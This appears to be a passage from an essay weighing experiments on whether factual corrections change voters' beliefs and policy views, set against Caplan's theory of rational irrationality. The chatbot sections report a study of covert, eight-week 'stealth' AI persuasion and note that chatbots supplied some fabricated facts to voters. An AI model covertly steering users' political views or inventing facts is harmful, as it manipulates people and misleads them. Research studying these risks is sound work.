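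Some supporters may also have repeated the FBI figures they had just read while still believing that crime was getting worse. Those who read the figures rated the article as less accurate and less fair than those who saw only Trump's claim. In the smaller sample, they also trusted federal crime statistics less. Similarly, Khanna and Sood's participants correctly reported an unwelcome result about gun bans but then called the study unconvincing.

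In a second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked participants to watch the first presidential debate and surveyed them right afterward. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half of the participants then read a correction saying that unemployment had fallen in both states. His supporters' beliefs about unemployment moved by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later, those who had read the correction were less likely to think he had won the debate, but no less likely to plan to vote for him.

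A candidate stands for many policies, so we can't infer much from these results about how people would vote in a referendum on one of them. Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020) measured both policy views and support for a candidate in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, they showed groups drawn from 2,480 voters misleading statements about immigration by Marine Le Pen, official facts about the refugee crisis, or both. The facts improved voters' knowledge but didn't change their conclusions about policy or their support for Le Pen.

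Barrera and colleagues found signs that even a correction makes voters think more about immigration, which helps a candidate who campaigns against it. A correction can therefore have two effects that cancel out. If three in every hundred voters abandon Le Pen because they learned the truth, and three others switch to her because they are thinking more about immigration, her support stays the same although some voters did act on what they learned. So unchanged support doesn't prove that beliefs don't influence votes.

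### Facts that matter to the voter

People may also ignore a correction because their opinion never depended on the mistaken belief. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) tests this explanation. Participants in two large online samples described a political opinion they held strongly, and a language model identified the belief they had presented as central to it. Some participants then read a factual argument against that belief, some read an argument against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, and the rest read something unrelated.

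Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they were aimed at, and the effect lasted at least a week. But people changed their opinion more, and for longer, when the argument addressed the reason they themselves had given for it. Fact-checking experiments may therefore change beliefs more than support partly because researchers correct facts that voters don't much care about. Most Republicans in 2025 expected tariffs to raise prices and supported them for other reasons, so a leaflet about prices would probably have had little effect on their support, and one about factory jobs would have been a better test.

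This result also counts against Malka and Adelman's view that people treat political beliefs as interchangeable excuses for a fixed loyalty. If they did, someone who lost one justification would pick up another, whichever belief the argument attacked. But Malka and Adelman were writing about loyalty to a party, and people may be more flexible about individual issues.

Fading can't explain the results of Nyhan and colleagues' crime experiment, because they asked for opinions of Trump in the same survey as the correction. It could still explain the results of their debate experiment, in which five days passed before they asked about voting.

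### Rent control and new housing

Experiments on single policies avoid the problem that voters judge candidates on many things at once. In *Why Do People Demand Rent Control?*, Müller and Gsottbauer (2021) asked 4,034 Germans how rent control affects rents and the supply of rental housing. One group then read that rent control in San Francisco had reduced the supply of rental housing by 15%, and another read that it had probably raised market rents in the long run. A third group read that more than 80% of the economists on an expert panel opposed rent control, and a control group read about Brexit. Everyone then answered the questions again and rated their support for rent control.

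Participants generally accepted the facts and acted on them. Compared with the control group, those who read about supply lowered their estimates of rent control's effect on supply by a further 3.5 percentage points, and those who read about rents raised their rent expectations by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. All three messages reduced support for rent control. The effect also appeared when participants chose whether a €100 donation would go to a lobby group for or against rent control.

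People who had expected supply to fall by less than 15% became more pessimistic, while those who had expected a larger fall became, if anything, slightly more optimistic. Both groups therefore moved towards the evidence. Left-wing participants started out more optimistic about rent control and changed their beliefs about supply more than others did. If they had been protecting a belief they enjoyed, they should have changed their beliefs least. Their larger change narrowed the gap in support between left and right by about a quarter.

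The facts had larger effects on participants who trusted them, but Müller and Gsottbauer measured this trust after participants had read the facts, so some may have distrusted the study because they disliked its result. Caplan expects a rationally irrational person to react this way. Others may have had good reasons to doubt that a result from one American city applied to Germany.

Telling participants that economists oppose rent control reduced support for it about twice as much as either of the other messages. But this message changed beliefs about supply less than the San Francisco figure did, and barely changed beliefs about rents. Many participants apparently accepted the economists' judgment that rent control is a bad policy without changing their minds much about what it does. Dividing the change in support by the change in either belief would therefore greatly exaggerate how strongly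 beliefs affect support.

Support for rent control depended more on whether people thought it was fair and whether they expected to gain from it than on their beliefs about its overall effects. A tenant who wants a lower rent and gets one has made no mistake, and someone who thinks landlords shouldn't profit from a shortage may support the policy whatever it does to supply. Rent control isn't a feel-good policy for these people, because it works by their own standards.

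Dolls, Schüle and Windsteiger (2025) found more resistance in a survey of 18,000 Germans. People who were told about rent control's harm to rents and supply supported it less, while those told that it can keep poorer tenants in their homes supported it more. But the more mistaken people were initially, the less the information affected them, apparently because their earlier beliefs influenced how credible and politically neutral they found it. Caplan would expect this, but so would someone who thinks voters make honest mistakes, because people who are sure of a belief have reason to doubt a stranger who contradicts it, whether or not the belief is pleasant.

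Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, who had found that Americans hold weak and changeable beliefs about housing supply, also tried to teach people about it. According to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY?* (2024), several of their lessons improved economic understanding and raised support for looser building rules, by 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations. If opinions followed a bell curve and the public were evenly split, shifts of that size would move 6 to 12 people in every hundred from opposition to support. The most effective lesson was an advocacy group's video that compared the housing market to a cruel game of musical chairs, according to the campaign group California YIMBY. The video worked two to three times as well as typical economic or political messages.

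Homeowners responded as much as renters did, although cheaper housing could reduce the value of their homes. They probably had not, then, opposed new building only out of self-interest and used bad economics as an excuse. The lessons had no significant effect on how many people wrote to their lawmakers, but that is weak evidence that the new opinions were empty. Writing a letter takes effort and one letter rarely changes a law, so even someone fully convinced may not bother.

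In Bet On It's *NIMBY Is Economic Illiteracy*, Caplan argues that an earlier survey by the same three researchers strongly supports his view that the public's ignorance of economics lies behind strict housing rules. The survey does support his claim that opponents of new building are sincere. But if a short video can correct part of their mistake, many of them had probably never heard the argument, as Friedman suspected of the Scandinavians who supported foreign aid.

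### Good news that people reject

The French carbon tax, with its revenue shared equally among adults, comes closest to the pattern Caplan predicts. Douenne reports that 70% of households would have come out ahead, but only 10% supported it. In *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, Douenne and Fabre (2022) gave some respondents accurate information about the plan. People who changed their beliefs became much more likely to support the tax, but the information changed beliefs only slightly, because opponents tended to discard favorable information.

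In an earlier version of the research, *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, Douenne and Fabre (2020) found that respondents overestimated their losses from the tax, doubted its environmental benefits, and wrongly thought it would hit the poor hardest. Douenne and Fabre estimated that correcting all three beliefs would have been enough to produce majority approval. Yet information could convince only a small minority, and when people revised their beliefs, they leaned towards pessimism.

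The estimate of majority approval requires some caution. Douenne and Fabre randomly assigned information to respondents, so they could separate the effect of a belief on approval from the effect of approval on belief. But this method measures the effect of beliefs only among the people whom the information convinced. If those people were unusually open-minded, the others might still reject the tax even after accepting every fact about it.

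It is also unclear what pleasure people would get from believing that a tax will make them poorer. Someone angry with the government may enjoy thinking the worst of its plans, and Douenne and Fabre do conclude that opposition to the tax made people more pessimistic about it. But they also consider distrust, which could produce the same pessimism without any enjoyment. People who think the government exaggerates the benefits of its taxes will discount good news about them and believe bad news. They may be mistaken to do so, but most people treat a salesman's claims with the same suspicion.

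### Shopping under a price cap

*Why Do Citizens Support Price Controls?* (Maldonado and Sautua, 2026) tested Caplan's theory with 821 university students in Bogotá. In groups of four, the students bought an imaginary product from sellers run by a computer. In a free market the price was 9 units, and everybody could buy in every round. Under a price cap of 7 units, fewer sellers would sell, so only half of the buyers got anything.

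After some free-market rounds, most of the students estimated how many buyers would succeed under the cap and chose whether later rounds should have one. Some then shopped under the cap, while others saw a chart of another group's results. Both sets then gave new estimates and chose again. In each group of four, one student's choice took effect, and the other three knew that theirs were hypothetical.

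Maldonado and Sautua first adapted Caplan's model. Let h be a person's honest estimate of how much better the cap is than the free market, and x the estimate that the person chooses to believe. The person picks x to make

B(x) − S(x − h) − C(x)

as large as possible. B is the pleasure of thinking well of the cap, S is the discomfort of fooling oneself, and C is the expected cost of choosing the worse market, which is zero if the choice is hypothetical. Bad news about the cap lowers h. If x stayed where it was, the discomfort would grow, so x falls too. In this version of the theory, even people who deceive themselves respond to information, so an experiment in which beliefs change doesn't refute it.

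If people enjoy thinking well of the cap, as the model assumes, students whose choices are decisive should become more pessimistic about it than students whose choices are hypothetical, even after the same news, because only the first group bears the consequences of a mistake. If people are simply uninformed and get no such pleasure, both groups should believe the same thing.

Maldonado and Sautua also explain why a belief might affect a vote that almost certainly won't change the outcome. A student whose choice is hypothetical has no material reason to follow her own estimate, so they assume that she feels uncomfortable choosing the market she thinks is worse. Brennan and Lomasky's patriots would have to feel very little of this discomfort, or never think about the consequences long enough to feel it.

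| Share of students | Saw a chart: before | Saw a chart: after | Shopped under the cap: before | Shopped under the cap: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the cap made it harder to buy | 40% | 57% | 54% | 88% |
| Chose the cap | 80% | 62% | 76% | 41% |

Students' beliefs and choices changed by almost the same amount. The chart raised the share of students who saw the problem by 17 percentage points and cut support for the cap by 18. Shopping under the cap had about twice as large an effect on both. The main analysis leaves out students who saw no problem with the cap but rejected it anyway. Excluding them makes beliefs and choices look more closely connected than they were, although Maldonado and Sautua report similar results for the full sample.

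Some students kept choosing a cap that they knew made it harder to buy. Of those who had shopped under it, 88% saw the problem and 41% chose the cap, so at least 29 out of every 88 who saw the problem, or about a third, chose it anyway. The same calculation gives at least a third for those who saw the chart. Their choice is consistent with expressive voting, but the cap did not lower their earnings. Over eight rounds, a student earned 20 units either way, from four purchases worth 2 units each and four worth 3 in the free market, or from four worth 5 each under the cap. The losses fell on the computerized sellers, so a student could choose the cap without making any mistake.

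Maldonado and Sautua report that students with decisive choices responded more strongly to both kinds of information, and conclude that responsibility disciplines beliefs as well as choices. This is some of the most direct evidence for Caplan's theory, since expressive voting gives people no reason to change their beliefs when their choice becomes decisive. But the equal earnings weaken this evidence too, because a student with a decisive choice lost nothing on average by choosing the cap. C was therefore close to zero for everyone, unless students misjudged their earnings or disliked the risk of getting nothing. Students with decisive choices may instead have studied the results more carefully because they were choosing for three other people. That would make their beliefs more accurate even if none of them had enjoyed believing in price caps.

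### Arguments from a chatbot

Most of these experiments used a few sentences of information. A chatbot can keep answering objections, so it is a tougher test of whether people's policy views can change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot and asked for their views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Some participants had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their position, while others talked to it about autumn.

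The argument moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. On a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, it moved 21 in every 100 people to the side the chatbot had argued for, if we count neutral answers as votes against. People who had supported a basic income moved almost twice as far as those who had opposed it. Caplan's theory suggests that supporters should have been harder to persuade, because a promise of money for everyone is easy to like.

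Velez and colleagues measured only whether people supported a basic income, not what they thought it would do. Participants may have become more pessimistic about its effect on work, or they may have kept the same expectations and cared about them more. The chatbot could also have made the opposite position sound more admirable. Brennan and Lomasky's theory allows for this, since voters can change sides when a different vote starts to feel better. The 21-point shift therefore shows that many policy opinions are loosely held, but not which of the two links caused it.

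Velez and colleagues chose a basic income partly because few Americans have firm views about it. Support for candidates is harder to shift. PsyPost reports an experiment in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, while the change in views on a basic income would be about 12 points on such a scale. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the comparison fits the idea that voters weigh any one argument about a candidate against everything else they know.

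Chatbots are unusually good at this kind of persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots outperformed ordinary campaign advertisements. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations. The chatbots were more persuasive, mainly because they could supply more information more quickly. Coached human experts could match a chatbot that was limited to human speed and message length.

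Giving people more evidence persuaded them, although it should have hardened their resistance if, as Caplan suggests, they treated evidence as a threat. The effect extended to behavior, since chatbots also raised nearly three times as much real money for a charity as professional fundraisers did. But people who are open to information may still judge it poorly. According to PsyPost, some of the facts that chatbots gave voters were fabricated, so a person who accepts a chatbot's case against tariffs might later accept an equally fluent case for them.

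The effects can last for weeks. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned four-week follow-up survey about a basic income. In an earlier test on the same platform, though, a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained after three weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with a chatbot about housing, immigration and economic policy made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, even though some of the chatbots had instructions to strengthen those beliefs. Voters who wanted reassurance should have welcomed a chatbot that took their side. Perhaps they were already as confident as they could be, or perhaps a long discussion made them notice how little they knew about the subject.

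### Free facts that few people ask for

In all these experiments, researchers presented the information directly to people, and voters who are free to ignore it may behave differently. Velez and colleagues also gave some participants a chatbot that, for eight weeks, slipped in a sentence or two against their view of a basic income whenever it fit the conversation. This moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open argument. People seldom discussed anything related to basic income, so the chatbot mentioned it in 3.4% of conversations, and never to 40% of participants.

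People rarely ask chatbots about politics on their own, either. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic for a week in late September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. The researcher Karthik Tadepalli similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects in experiments have no visible counterpart in real politics.

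Rational ignorance can explain most of this. If a person's time is worth $20 an hour, one minute spent asking a chatbot about tariffs costs 33 cents. That is over 3,000 times what a selfish voter expects to lose from a wrong vote in a national referendum. Even to a mildly altruistic voter, the answer might be worth only 20 cents. Chatbots have cut the time it takes to learn about trade policy from several evenings to a minute, but for most voters that minute is still worth more than the answer.

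Caplan's theory depends on people avoiding unwelcome facts in particular. Velez and colleagues cite research showing that many people avoid political content when they can, but someone who turns off the news misses welcome facts too. Participants who received the hidden arguments said they were less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend. They still used it about as much as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to do so. Their reluctance may have come from disliking having their views challenged or from noticing that the chatbot was trying to manipulate them. Velez and colleagues couldn't separate these reasons because they had no group whose chatbot slipped in arguments that people already agreed with.

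Two studies come closer to showing that people avoid information to protect their beliefs. Robbett and Matthews found that people looked up answers to political questions less often than to neutral ones, even when the answers were free, and Peterson and Iyengar found that partisans chose different sources. But people in both studies might have thought they already knew the answer or knew whom to trust. A researcher could run a stricter test by paying tariff supporters to read a short report on tariffs and jobs, and randomly varying whether the title reveals that the findings are good or bad for tariffs. People with no belief to protect should take the money whichever title they see.
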